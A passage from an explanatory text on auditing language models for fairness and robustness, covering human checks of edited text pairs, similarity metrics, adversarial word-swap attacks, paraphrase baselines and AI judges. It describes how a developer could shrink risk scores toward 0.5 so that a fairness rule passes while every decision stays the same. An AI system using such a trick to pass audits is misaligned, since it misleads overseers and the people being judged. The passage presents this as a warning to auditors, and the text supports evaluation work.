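Majority votes made the agreement look stronger than it was. Of the individual answers about the random pairs, 70.9% favoured equal treatment, compared with 78.8% of the majority verdicts. These workers were also asked to predict what the average American would say. This probably made little difference, since the workers who judged the 720 pairs gave nearly the same answers for themselves as for the average American.

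#### How well the learned function did

The function learned from 5,490 pairs, and only one person had judged most of them. To test these judgements, the researchers took 500 pairs that both the worker and the function had labelled similar, choosing those with the least certain predictions. They asked two more people about each pair. The majority of the three people rejected the "similar" label for 47% of the pairs, so one person's judgement is unreliable in difficult cases.

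After retraining the function with the corrected answers, the researchers tested it on the 500 random pairs. At its most balanced setting, it accepted 86.8% of the pairs people had accepted and rejected 46.6% of those they had rejected. The average of the two, called *balanced accuracy*, is 66.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its ordinary accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% an auditor would get by calling every pair similar.

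At these rates, filtering the 500 pairs with the function would keep about 342 of the 394 that people accepted and 57 of the 106 they rejected. The share of rejected pairs would fall from 21% to 14%, but the filter would also discard 52 accepted pairs. The function is useful for deciding which pairs people should check first, but it can't replace their check.

The human check affects the result of a fairness test. The researchers trained an ordinary toxicity classifier several times and found that it labelled the two comments differently in 21.5% of all generated test pairs. In a separate set of training runs, the figure was 17.9% for the random pairs that people had accepted.

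Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly to judge high-stakes systems. The workers all lived in the United States, and the study did not recruit experts in discrimination law or people with a direct stake in the decisions. The researchers recommend asking both groups and repeating the exercise as language changes. They also point out that, instead of using a majority vote, an auditor could require equal treatment whenever even one participant thinks it necessary, which would keep more pairs in the test.

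### Which people count as similar

Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people are, and two studies of criminal defendants tried to derive one from human judgements. The studies used tables of personal data instead of text, but an auditor could apply the same methods to a language model that reads case files.

#### Learning a scale from risk ratings

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 20 Americans who had served on a jury to rate how likely each of 200 real defendants was to commit another crime within two years. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to make the same prediction. The researchers assumed that two defendants with similar ratings were similar people, and looked for a measure of distance that fitted the ratings. In its simplest form, the distance is

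$$d(x,x') = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is a fact about a defendant, such as age, and $w_i$ is the learned weight of that fact. Suppose two defendants differ by 1 unit in age and 0.5 units in previous convictions. With equal weights of 1, their distance is √1.25 ≈ 1.12. If the weights learned from the ratings are 0.2 for age and 2 for convictions, their distance is √0.7 ≈ 0.84, so they count as more alike.

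The researchers tested the learned distances on defendants whose ratings they had held back. The distances were only slightly better than an unweighted distance at predicting a defendant's rating from those of the most similar defendants, but they were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's.

The method's assumption is doubtful because a risk rating isn't a judgement about fairness. If the raters believe that young people reoffend more, the learned scale will treat age as a real difference between defendants, even if the same raters would call it unfair to punish someone for being young. The raters also drew different conclusions from the same rating. One rater granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, while others granted it to none.

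#### Asking two communities separately

Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked about fairness directly and split the question in two. Annotators first looked at pairs of defendants and said whether a risk tool should treat them similarly. Shah fitted a distance to their answers, on which a value of 1 or less means that two people are in a similar situation. Then 30 Black and 30 white respondents each saw 200 such pairs with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference between the scores was acceptable. The resulting rule for community $k$ is

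$$d_k(x,x') \le 1 \;\Rightarrow\; |h(x)-h(x')| \le \varepsilon_k$$

where $h$ is the risk score, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the largest gap that the community accepts.

The median acceptable gap was 0.035 for Black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents. The study doesn't establish that the groups differ, because the plausible range for the difference, −0.035 to 0.075, includes zero. Disagreement within each group was larger than the difference between the medians. The middle half of answers ran from 0.020 to 0.100 among Black respondents and from 0.035 to 0.178 among white respondents.

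Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because each group judged only defendants of its own race. Stricter answers could have come from the respondents' standards or from the defendants they saw. An auditor who wants to compare communities should show the same pairs to all of them.

Shah also shows how a developer could satisfy such a rule without treating anyone differently. With medians that Shah had calculated in another way (0.039 and 0.063), one model exceeded the acceptable gap on 22% of similar pairs. Shah then moved every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5. After this change no pair broke the rule, but all the decisions stayed the same. For example, two defendants' scores of 0.70 and 0.45 would become 0.52 and 0.495. The gap falls from 0.25 to 0.025, but a court that detains everyone above 0.5 would still detain the first defendant and release the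 second. An auditor who asks people about score gaps therefore also needs to check the decisions.

### Whether a rewording keeps the meaning

Robustness researchers often generate edits with an *attack*, a program that searches for a small change that causes a model to make a mistake. A typical attack swaps words for supposed synonyms until the model's answer changes. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two well-known attacks of this kind and found that many of their edits changed the text's meaning. One edit turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

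Earlier studies had often missed this because they asked people how *similar* the two texts were, and readers may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" replaces only one word but changes the meaning. Morris and colleagues therefore asked people whether the changes *preserved the meaning*, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed accepting an edit only if its average score is at least 4, which means people on average agree that it preserves the meaning. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

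The researchers then adjusted TextFooler, the attack with the higher score, to meet this standard. Asking people about every edit during the search would have been too slow, so they used people's ratings to set limits for automatic filters. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set a minimum of 0.98 for whole sentences and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on three sets of reviews. Attack success is the percentage of texts for which the program found an edit that fooled the model.

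| Reviews | Meaning score before | Meaning score after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85% | 14% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93% | 5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 87% | 11% |

On two further datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, the attack's success rate fell from about 95% to 7% and 15%. The strict limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded on 53% to 87% of texts. Removing the grammar checker made almost no difference.

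Some of the drop may come from the filters, since a strict limit on word similarity also excludes good paraphrases that use very different words. The true success rate of valid edits could be higher than 5% to 15%. Some individual edits may also have changed the meaning, even with an average near 4. An auditor with a few hundred pairs can avoid both problems by having people check each pair.

### Edits that change the right answer

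*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* points out that a change can preserve a text's meaning without preserving the right answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a sentence, but it changes the answer if the model's task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. Changes that alter the meaning but not the answer are also common. For example, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd, but a reader can probably still tell that it is praise.

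Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give a text its original label after it has been edited. They showed 378 people reviews from the same three sources Morris and colleagues used, some edited by one of nine attacks, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. People's labels differed from the original for 28% of the edited reviews. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for only about 17 percentage points. Auditors who run this check should include unedited texts, or they will count raters' ordinary mistakes as faults in the edits.

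People gave the original label to only 55% of the texts altered by the two worst attacks, BAE and CLARE, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler, the figure was 86%, not significantly below the 89% for unedited reviews. TextFooler's edits therefore usually left the sentiment clear, even though they scored only 3.28 for meaning. Whether they are valid depends on whether the auditor asks about meaning or about the label, and the label is what matters for a sentiment classifier.

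Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used a stricter standard in *Adversarial GLUE*, a robustness test built with 14 attack methods. They kept a generated text only if at least four of five people agreed on its label and that label matched the original. About 90% of the generated texts failed this check. The researchers had selected edits that fooled several models, which may have favoured edits that also confuse people.

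Models still did badly on the texts that passed the human checks. ELECTRA, for example, averaged 93 on the ordinary version of the test and 42 on the final adversarial version, which also included examples written by people. Human checks therefore remove false alarms without hiding real failures. But the score of 42 doesn't estimate how often ELECTRA would fail on everyday rewording, because the researchers chose texts that similar models had got wrong.

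An edit's type is a good guide to how much checking it needs. Typos rarely changed the meaning in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. But when the researchers deleted words, replaced them with synonyms, added or removed a "not", or changed the word order, 49% of the resulting texts no longer made sense and another 12% made sense but needed a different label. An auditor could check a sample of the typos and all of the riskier edits.

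### Counting only the pairs that people accept

Once people have judged the pairs, the auditor can compute the flip rate on the accepted ones alone:

$$\text{valid flip rate} = \frac{\text{accepted pairs on which the model's answer changes}}{\text{all accepted pairs}}$$

Suppose an auditor tests a moderation model on 100 pairs and the model's answer changes on 30 of them. The raw flip rate is 30%. People then reject 20 of the pairs, including 15 of the 30 on which the answer changed. That leaves 15 changed answers among the 80 accepted pairs, so the valid flip rate is 15/80, or about 19%.

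| | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept the pair | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| People reject the pair | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Half of the apparent failures came from faulty pairs. Removing faulty pairs can also raise the flip rate. If only 2 of the 20 rejected pairs had been among the 30 that flipped, the valid flip rate would be 28/80, or 35%, compared with 30% before the correction.

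Some rejected pairs can still be useful. Suppose 12 of them contain nonsense, and people say that the other 8 should get different answers, like the two versions of the film review. The auditor should discard the 12 and keep the 8 for a separate test, in which the model fails if its answer doesn't change. If the answer changes on 6 of the 8, the model missed 2 differences that matter. This test catches a model that gets a low flip rate by giving every comment the same answer.

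The valid flip rate depends on the rule for accepting pairs, so the auditor should choose that rule in advance and report it. Raters should also judge the pairs without seeing the model's answers. If they see that an answer changed, they may excuse the change by pointing to a difference between the texts that they would otherwise have overlooked.

A low rate of changed predictions applies only to the texts tested. Zhang and colleagues studied classifiers trained to resist synonym swaps. For about 96% of the reviews, they could change one or two other words to get a new sentence in which a swap altered the prediction. People would probably reject some of those swaps, such as the one between "bad" and "unhealthy", but the result is a reason to test several versions of each sentence.

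Human checks are practical at the scale of most audits. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, checking one edited text took about a minute. At that speed, five people could each judge 100 pairs of original and edited texts in a little over eight hours of combined work. Their answers identify the edits that shouldn't matter, but the auditor still needs to measure how far those edits change people's own judgements.

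## Comparing how far models and people shift when a text changes

People can agree that an edit shouldn't matter and still react to it. To compare their reactions with a model's, an auditor collects answers from people and the model on both the original and edited texts, then measures how far each set of answers shifted. The size of the shift means little by itself, because a model may change many of its answers after any edit.

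### Four ways to measure a shift

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of edits that change the answer. *Mutual information* measures how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the edited ones:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab}\,\ln\frac{p_{ab}}{p_a\,q_b}$$

$p_{ab}$ is the share of texts with answer $a$ before the edit and $b$ after it, $p_a$ is the share with answer $a$ before, and $q_b$ is the share with answer $b$ after. The score is measured in nats. A score of 0 means the answers before and after the edit are unrelated, and researchers usually read a higher score as a sign of stability.

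*Per-item divergence* uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. For each text, the auditor computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the edit, then averages the results. If the probability of "yes" drops from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes", so the flip rate does not count the change, but the divergence is 0.021. For human raters, the auditor can replace the probabilities with the share of raters who chose each answer, which requires many raters per text.

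These measures don't show the direction of a shift. Suppose that changing applicants' names from male to female alters 10 of 100 loan decisions. If all 10 go from approval to rejection, the approval rate falls by 10 points. If five change each way, it stays the same. The flip rate is 10% in both cases. A *signed regression coefficient*, $\beta$, distinguishes them:

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

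$\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's score on text $i$. $d_i$ is +1 if the auditor changed a man into a woman and −1 for the reverse, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the change that the direction of the swap doesn't explain. If one biography's score for "professor" falls by 0.6 when its subject becomes a woman, and another's rises by 0.4 when its subject becomes a man, the estimate of $\beta$ is −0.5. Random changes tend to cancel out, so the estimate stays close to 0 for a model that is unstable but treats both genders alike.

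### What MedPerturb found

MedPerturb, the earlier of the two triage studies, compared such shifts in models and people. Gourabathina and colleagues took 100 patient messages and summaries and had a language model write four edited versions of each. One version swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of", and one made the tone more colourful with exclamations and words like "really". For another 100 cases, from medical exams and dermatology, GPT-4 generated a conversation between a doctor and a patient and a summary of the patient's replies. With the originals, this made 800 clinical contexts.

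Three of the 36 medical students read each context and answered yes or no on whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed a resource such as a test or referral. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the same questions. The dataset contains 7,200 human answers and 28,800 model answers.

For the gender and style edits, the students' answers had higher mutual information than the models' on nearly every question, so the researchers concluded that these edits influence models more than people. For the conversations and summaries, they measured the percentage of recommendations that changed (the flip rate, for yes-or-no answers). The students changed about 20% more of their recommendations than the models. After reading summaries, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals 20% less often, while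 the models' averages mostly stayed about the same.

MedPerturb's overall conclusion is that models react more to gender and style, while people react more to text that a model has generated.

### Why the two halves are hard to compare

The researchers chose mutual information for the gender and style edits because the models almost never recommended self-care and almost always recommended resources, so averages revealed little. But mutual information is also hard to interpret when nearly all the answers are the same, as these examples with 100 cases show:

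| Answers before and after the edit | Flip rate | Mutual information | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 99 "yes" each time, with a different exception | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.056 |
| Model: 99 "yes" each time, with the same exception | 0% | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| People: 50 "yes" each time, 20 answers change | 20% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| People: 50 "yes" each time, 80 answers change | 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |

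The model with a different exception each time has a mutual information score of almost 0, while the people who change 20 answers score 0.19. The people therefore look far more stable, although their advice changed for ten times as many patients. The model's low score is correct in a narrow sense, since its first set of answers doesn't help to predict where the next exception will fall. But even a model that never changes an answer scores only 0.056, because there is little to predict when almost every answer is "yes". People who change 80 answers also score the same as people who change 20, because mutual information doesn't distinguish keeping most answers from reversing most of them.

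The students' higher scores could therefore come partly from their more even mix of answers. The flip rate, by contrast, can make judges with one-sided answers look more consistent. A judge who answers "yes" to 99% of cases both times can't change more than 2% of the answers, while an evenly split judge could change all of them. If the models' answers were as one-sided on the exam and dermatology cases, this would have kept their flip rate low on the conversations and summaries. The models gave nearly every patient the same advice, which could have contributed to both halves of the conclusion.

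The human shifts are also hard to interpret because no student saw two versions of the same case. This kept students from noticing the edits, but a changed answer may just be another student's opinion. Fleiss' kappa among the students was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. With a kappa of 0.3 and evenly split answers, two students who read the same unedited case would disagree 35% of the time.

The change in the students' average advice is better evidence, because random differences between students wouldn't consistently favour self-care. Still, Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may have left out symptoms. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so a symptom the doctor didn't ask about might never reach the summary. If so, the students had good reason to change their advice, and the models may have been wrong to keep theirs steady.

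### The paraphrase baseline

A gender swap changes the words of a text as well as the patient's gender, and a model might react to the new words alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, separate the two by comparing the edit under test with a neutral paraphrase of the same size. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the share of the text's tokens that the edit changes.
2. Have a language model reword the original without changing its meaning, altering about the same share of tokens. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and allowed up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point.
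3. Measure how far the edit and the paraphrase each move the tested model from its original answer.
4. Test whether the edit moves it further than the paraphrase does.

One patient message described arm pain after sneezing. The gender swap changed one of its 58 tokens, so the matching paraphrase only replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". Matching the size matters because rewording more of a message changes more answers. Raising the reworded share from 5% to 60% of the tokens increased the flip rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the self-care question from 6% to 14%.

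The researchers first tried the baseline on 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant. A small DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers after gender swaps and 14.1% after paraphrases, a difference that was not significant. A larger version changed only 7.4% and 6.0%, but the difference was significant (p = 0.038). The larger model therefore gave clearer evidence of reacting to gender itself, although it changed fewer answers overall.

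They then repeated MedPerturb's gender and style tests on two Llama models. Combining four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for the colourful tone on the smaller model. No gender edit had a significant effect. On the self-care question, the colourful tone changed the smaller model's answers more often than paraphrases did, by 17 percentage points.

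This weakens the claim that models react to a patient's gender in particular. It doesn't show that models are as steady as people, because Yang and colleagues didn't test any people. The retest also left out GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med, and with 100 cases it could easily have missed small effects.

A model can still harm patients even if gender swaps change its answers no more often than neutral paraphrases do. A patient who gets worse advice after a gender swap is no better off if a neutral rewording would have had the same effect. The paraphrase baseline helps to identify the cause of the changes, but a 14.1% flip rate on neutral paraphrases is itself a robustness problem.

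#### Whether the baseline can detect a real effect

A test this strict might never detect an effect, so the researchers tried it on an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, at least 84 percentage points more than after paraphrases. As a negative control, the researchers asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was only just significant (p = 0.046). For the larger model, the extra year had almost no effect. In simulations without a true effect, the tests gave false positives about 4% of the time.

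The method also detected gender bias in a task where earlier research had suggested it would appear. Two Qwen3 models classified the people in 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and a drop of 0.5 would take an even chance down to 38%. The models gave most of their answers such high probability that a shift of this size rarely changed them. For the larger model, gender swaps changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the per-item divergences and the regression still detected the smaller model's bias, but the flip rate and mutual information did not.

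That result is a reason for caution about another of the paper's findings, that none of the 14 demographic changes tested on DiscrimEval moved either Llama model significantly more than paraphrases did. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. In 70 of these scenarios, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. However, all five measures used to compare demographic changes with paraphrases ignored direction. If paraphrases push answers up and down at random while a change of race mostly pushes them up, the two can look equally large.

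The raw average shift is not enough to show a demographic effect, because paraphrases sometimes push answers in one direction too. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2, paraphrases significantly changed the probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. For a fairness audit, it therefore makes sense to compare the signed shift in the average answer after the demographic change with the signed shift after a paraphrase of the same size.

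#### Limits of the baseline

Some paraphrases alter the meaning. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased the message about sneezing to match a long, colourful rewrite, it added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", a detail the patient hadn't given and a doctor might care about. A paraphrase that adds clinical details will change more answers than pure rewording would, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Auditors can reduce this problem by having people check the paraphrases as well as the edits.

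Long edits are also hard to match with paraphrases of the same size. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough to the intended size, and the rest fell short. This makes the baseline too easy to exceed for the colourful tone, the only edit that exceeded it. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because half of the paraphrases for that tone reached at least 97% of the intended size.

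The kind of rewording may matter as much as the amount. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded the instructions for a labelling task in several ways that kept their meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the results by 3 percentage points, which was not significant, while the version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. An auditor who compares a rearranged text with a baseline made by swapping synonyms could mistake sensitivity to sentence structure for something else.

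Per-item divergence needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that the scoring rule can also exaggerate how sensitive a model is to rewording.

### A baseline for people

No published study appears to have measured the same baseline in people. Yang and colleagues tested only models, and the students in MedPerturb read no neutral paraphrases. Without this baseline, an auditor can't tell whether people who changed their answers after a gender swap did so because of the gender, because of the wording or by chance.

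People probably react to changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* cites survey research from 1981 in which such changes to questions led to different answers. People and models may also be less consistent on the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, when prompts were reworded, models generally changed their labels more on texts that people disagreed about, though the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied by model.

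An auditor could randomly assign raters to read the original, the edited version or a neutral paraphrase of each text. Suppose student raters who read the original disagree with those who read the gender-swapped version on 34% of cases, and with those who read the paraphrase on 33%. The gender swap then adds about one percentage point. If a model changes its answer on 15% of cases after the gender swap and 14% after the paraphrase, the swap adds one point for the model too. Without the paraphrases, the students would look more than twice as sensitive to gender as the model. Subtracting the paraphrase result also removes most of the ordinary disagreement between raters, so no rater has to read the same case twice.

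### Run-to-run variation as a control

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt because their output is partly random. An auditor can measure this variation by repeating each prompt several times unchanged. This control takes less work than paraphrasing, but it doesn't rule out shifts that any rewording could cause.

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, audited 18 models that rate customer-service workers from transcripts of their calls. The models answered questions such as "Did the agent greet the customer?", stated their confidence and wrote feedback. The researchers changed details of 3,000 real transcripts, including the worker's name, pronouns and manner of speaking, or added information such as past performance scores. They measured changes in yes-or-no answers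 with the flip rate and changes in scores with the *mean absolute score difference*:

$$\text{MASD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |s_i - s'_i|$$

where $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the scores for two versions of transcript $i$. If two workers' scores move from 80 to 74 and from 60 to 64, the result is (6 + 4)/2 = 5 points.

On average across the models, changing the worker's gender changed 6.8% of answers, and using a name associated with another ethnicity changed 6.0%. The rate rose to 9.7% when the researchers also added cultural or linguistic cues, such as a few Spanish words. The audit also reports a "robustness" rate of 3.8%, apparently the share of answers that changed when the transcript stayed the same. The demographic edits therefore changed more answers than random variation did.

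That doesn't show that the models reacted to gender or ethnicity. Repeating an unedited transcript shows how much the model's output varies when the words stay the same, but a new name also changes the words. Adding Spanish words changes more of the text than replacing a name does, which could explain part of the increase from 6.0% to 9.7%. Paraphrases of matching length would have tested this.

Yang and colleagues found that results on MedPerturb differed greatly between two controls, run-to-run variation and a paraphrase baseline. They measured run-to-run variation by asking each question ten times. The effect of the edit exceeded this variation in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two for gender swaps. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline, both for the colourful-tone edit. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of control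 may not explain the whole difference.

The contact-centre results still matter to the workers, because a rating that depends on a name is unreliable whatever the cause. But the flip rate and the mean absolute score difference don't show whether the changes favour women or men. The researchers also didn't ask human reviewers to rate both versions, so the audit can't show whether models would be less consistent than the reviewers they replace. Notes about a worker's past performance had the largest effects, changing up to 16.4% of answers, and human reviewers might well react to such notes too.

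### When people change their answers and the model doesn't

A low flip rate is a good sign only if the edit shouldn't matter. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) pointed out that early language models reacted to irrelevant changes in wording but sometimes reacted too little to important ones, such as instructions that didn't fit the task.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios. They changed a few words of each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed but most of the text stayed the same. The 374 participants in the United States read either the original or the reworded scenarios and rated each act from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. The table shows average ratings for some of the scenarios:

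| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| "Broke" → "took" the hand of a wounded combatant to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

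Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25.

Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones, so an audit of the originals alone would have missed the problem. People rated all the original acts as either clearly good or clearly bad, so even a model that only sorted the acts into those two groups would have had a high correlation on them.

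An average shift can also hide which items' ratings changed. Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more than the GPT models' did, but often on different scenarios from the ones where people's ratings shifted. An auditor should therefore compare signed shifts item by item. For the change from "wrongfully" to "rightfully", people's ratings fell by 3.95 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.05, a gap of 3.90. For the wounded combatant, people's ratings rose by 1.14 and GPT-4o-mini's by 1.35, a gap of 0.21. All four models are old, so these gaps are weak evidence about current systems.

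#### Survey wording

People had good reason to change their ratings in the moral scenarios, but in surveys they also react to wording that arguably shouldn't matter. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether nine models react the same way. They made 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each with an original and a changed version. Some pairs used five kinds of change known to influence people, such as reversing the order of the options or asking people whether they agree with a statement, which makes them more likely to say yes. Other pairs only added typos, which earlier studies had found not to affect people's answers.

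The researchers collected 50 answers to each version and measured the change in the number of answers that the human bias would favour. If a model says that the country has become "more united" in 20 of 50 answers to a neutral question, and says "yes" in 30 of 50 answers to "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?", the shift is 10 answers in the direction of the human bias. For each kind of question, the researchers then tested whether the average shift differed from zero.

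No model reacted as people do to all five kinds of change, and every model reacted significantly to typos. The largest Llama 2 model without extra training on human feedback was the most human-like, but its answers still shifted significantly with typos for three of the five kinds of question. Models with that extra training generally reacted less to the wording changes that influence people and more to typos. A model's ability to reproduce the distribution of human opinions didn't predict how well it reproduced these reactions, so auditors need to test the two separately.

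The human data came from earlier studies, and nobody asked people these particular pairs of questions, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers shifted in the expected direction but not whether they shifted as far as people's would. Some of the question sets were also small. Only 40 pairs tested whether "forbid" and "not allow" get different answers, so a model could show no significant shift just because there were too few pairs.

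#### Fixed answers

Sometimes a model doesn't react to a change in the text because it favours one answer whatever the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models questions such as whether someone who will "probably" be at a party "might" be there. Regardless of the logic, most models leaned towards one answer, some towards "yes" and others towards "no", whereas people in surveys tend to say "yes".

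To detect models that favour one answer, Hasan and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no", then report the lower figure. A model that always answers "yes" gets 100% and 0%, so its score is 0. Only 9 of the 29 models scored better than chance. An auditor can use the same check before treating a low flip rate as a sign of robustness.

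Models may be worse at adjusting to a change of context when safety is at stake. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly kept their answer after the context changed more often in safety scenarios than in everyday ones, by an average of 11.9 percentage points. The study didn't measure how often people make the same mistake. An auditor could measure this by giving human raters the same scenarios as the model, before and after the change.

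## Testing whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters

An audit of a chatbot can produce far more text than people have time to read. Asking 500 questions about each of eight groups and collecting five replies to each question produces 20,000 replies. Three people who each spent two minutes on every reply would need 2,000 hours in total. Many auditors therefore use an AI judge. To test the judge, they have people rate a small sample of the same replies and compute a correlation or a kappa between the two sets of ratings. *AccessEval*, a benchmark for disability bias, reported rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between its judges and people.

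Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that researchers have no established threshold at which a correlation or an F1 score justifies replacing human raters with an AI judge. A single human rater wouldn't agree perfectly with the other raters either.

### What one agreement figure can miss

Suppose an audit tests whether a chatbot's replies are more biased when users mention a disability. People and a judge rate ten replies from 1 (unbiased) to 7 (extremely biased):

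| Raters | Replies to users who mention no disability | Replies to users who mention one | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.0 |
| AI judge | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.0 |

The judge misses the whole difference between the two sets of replies. Its rank correlation with people is still 0.95, higher than any in *AccessEval*, because it ranks the replies within each set correctly. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, by contrast, the judge's scores covered a wider range than people's, so the judge could exaggerate a difference between groups.

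Pooled agreement can hide differences between groups. If a judge agrees with people on 144 of 160 replies about one group (90%) and on 26 of 40 about another (65%), the overall figure is 85%. Reporting the groups separately helps only if each has enough replies. Agreement on 7 of 8 replies is about 88%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

### Comparing the judge with each human rater

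Calderon and colleagues' *alternative annotator test* checks whether the judge represents a panel of raters about as well as one of the panel's own members does. At least three people rate the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, which the judge also rates. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, measure how well that rater's answer fits the answers of the remaining raters, and do the same for the judge's answer. For labels, the fit is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label.
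3. Compute the share of items on which the judge fits at least as well as the left-out rater ($\rho^f$), and the share on which the rater fits at least as well as the judge ($\rho^h$). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the cost of human ratings. If the result is statistically significant, the judge wins against that rater.
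5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for the number of tests, and compute the share of raters against whom the judge wins. The judge passes if it wins against at least half.

Suppose three trained students rate 100 comments, and the auditor leaves one of them out. The judge fits the other two students' ratings better on 12 comments, the left-out student fits them better on 14, and the two tie on 74. The judge therefore does at least as well as the student on 86% of comments ($\rho^f$), and the student does at least as well as the judge on 88% ($\rho^h$). With an allowance of 0.15, the judge only has to exceed 73%, so it can "win" (p ≈ 0.006) even though it fits the panel slightly worse than the student it would replace. With an allowance of 0.10, it has to exceed 78%, and the same data are no longer significant (p ≈ 0.06).

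Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. It is largest for experts because their time costs the most and their ratings are usually the most reliable. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, the models failed nearly every test with an allowance below 0.05 and passed nearly every test with one above 0.3. An auditor who picks the allowance after seeing the results can therefore get almost any verdict.

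#### Rare labels and minority views

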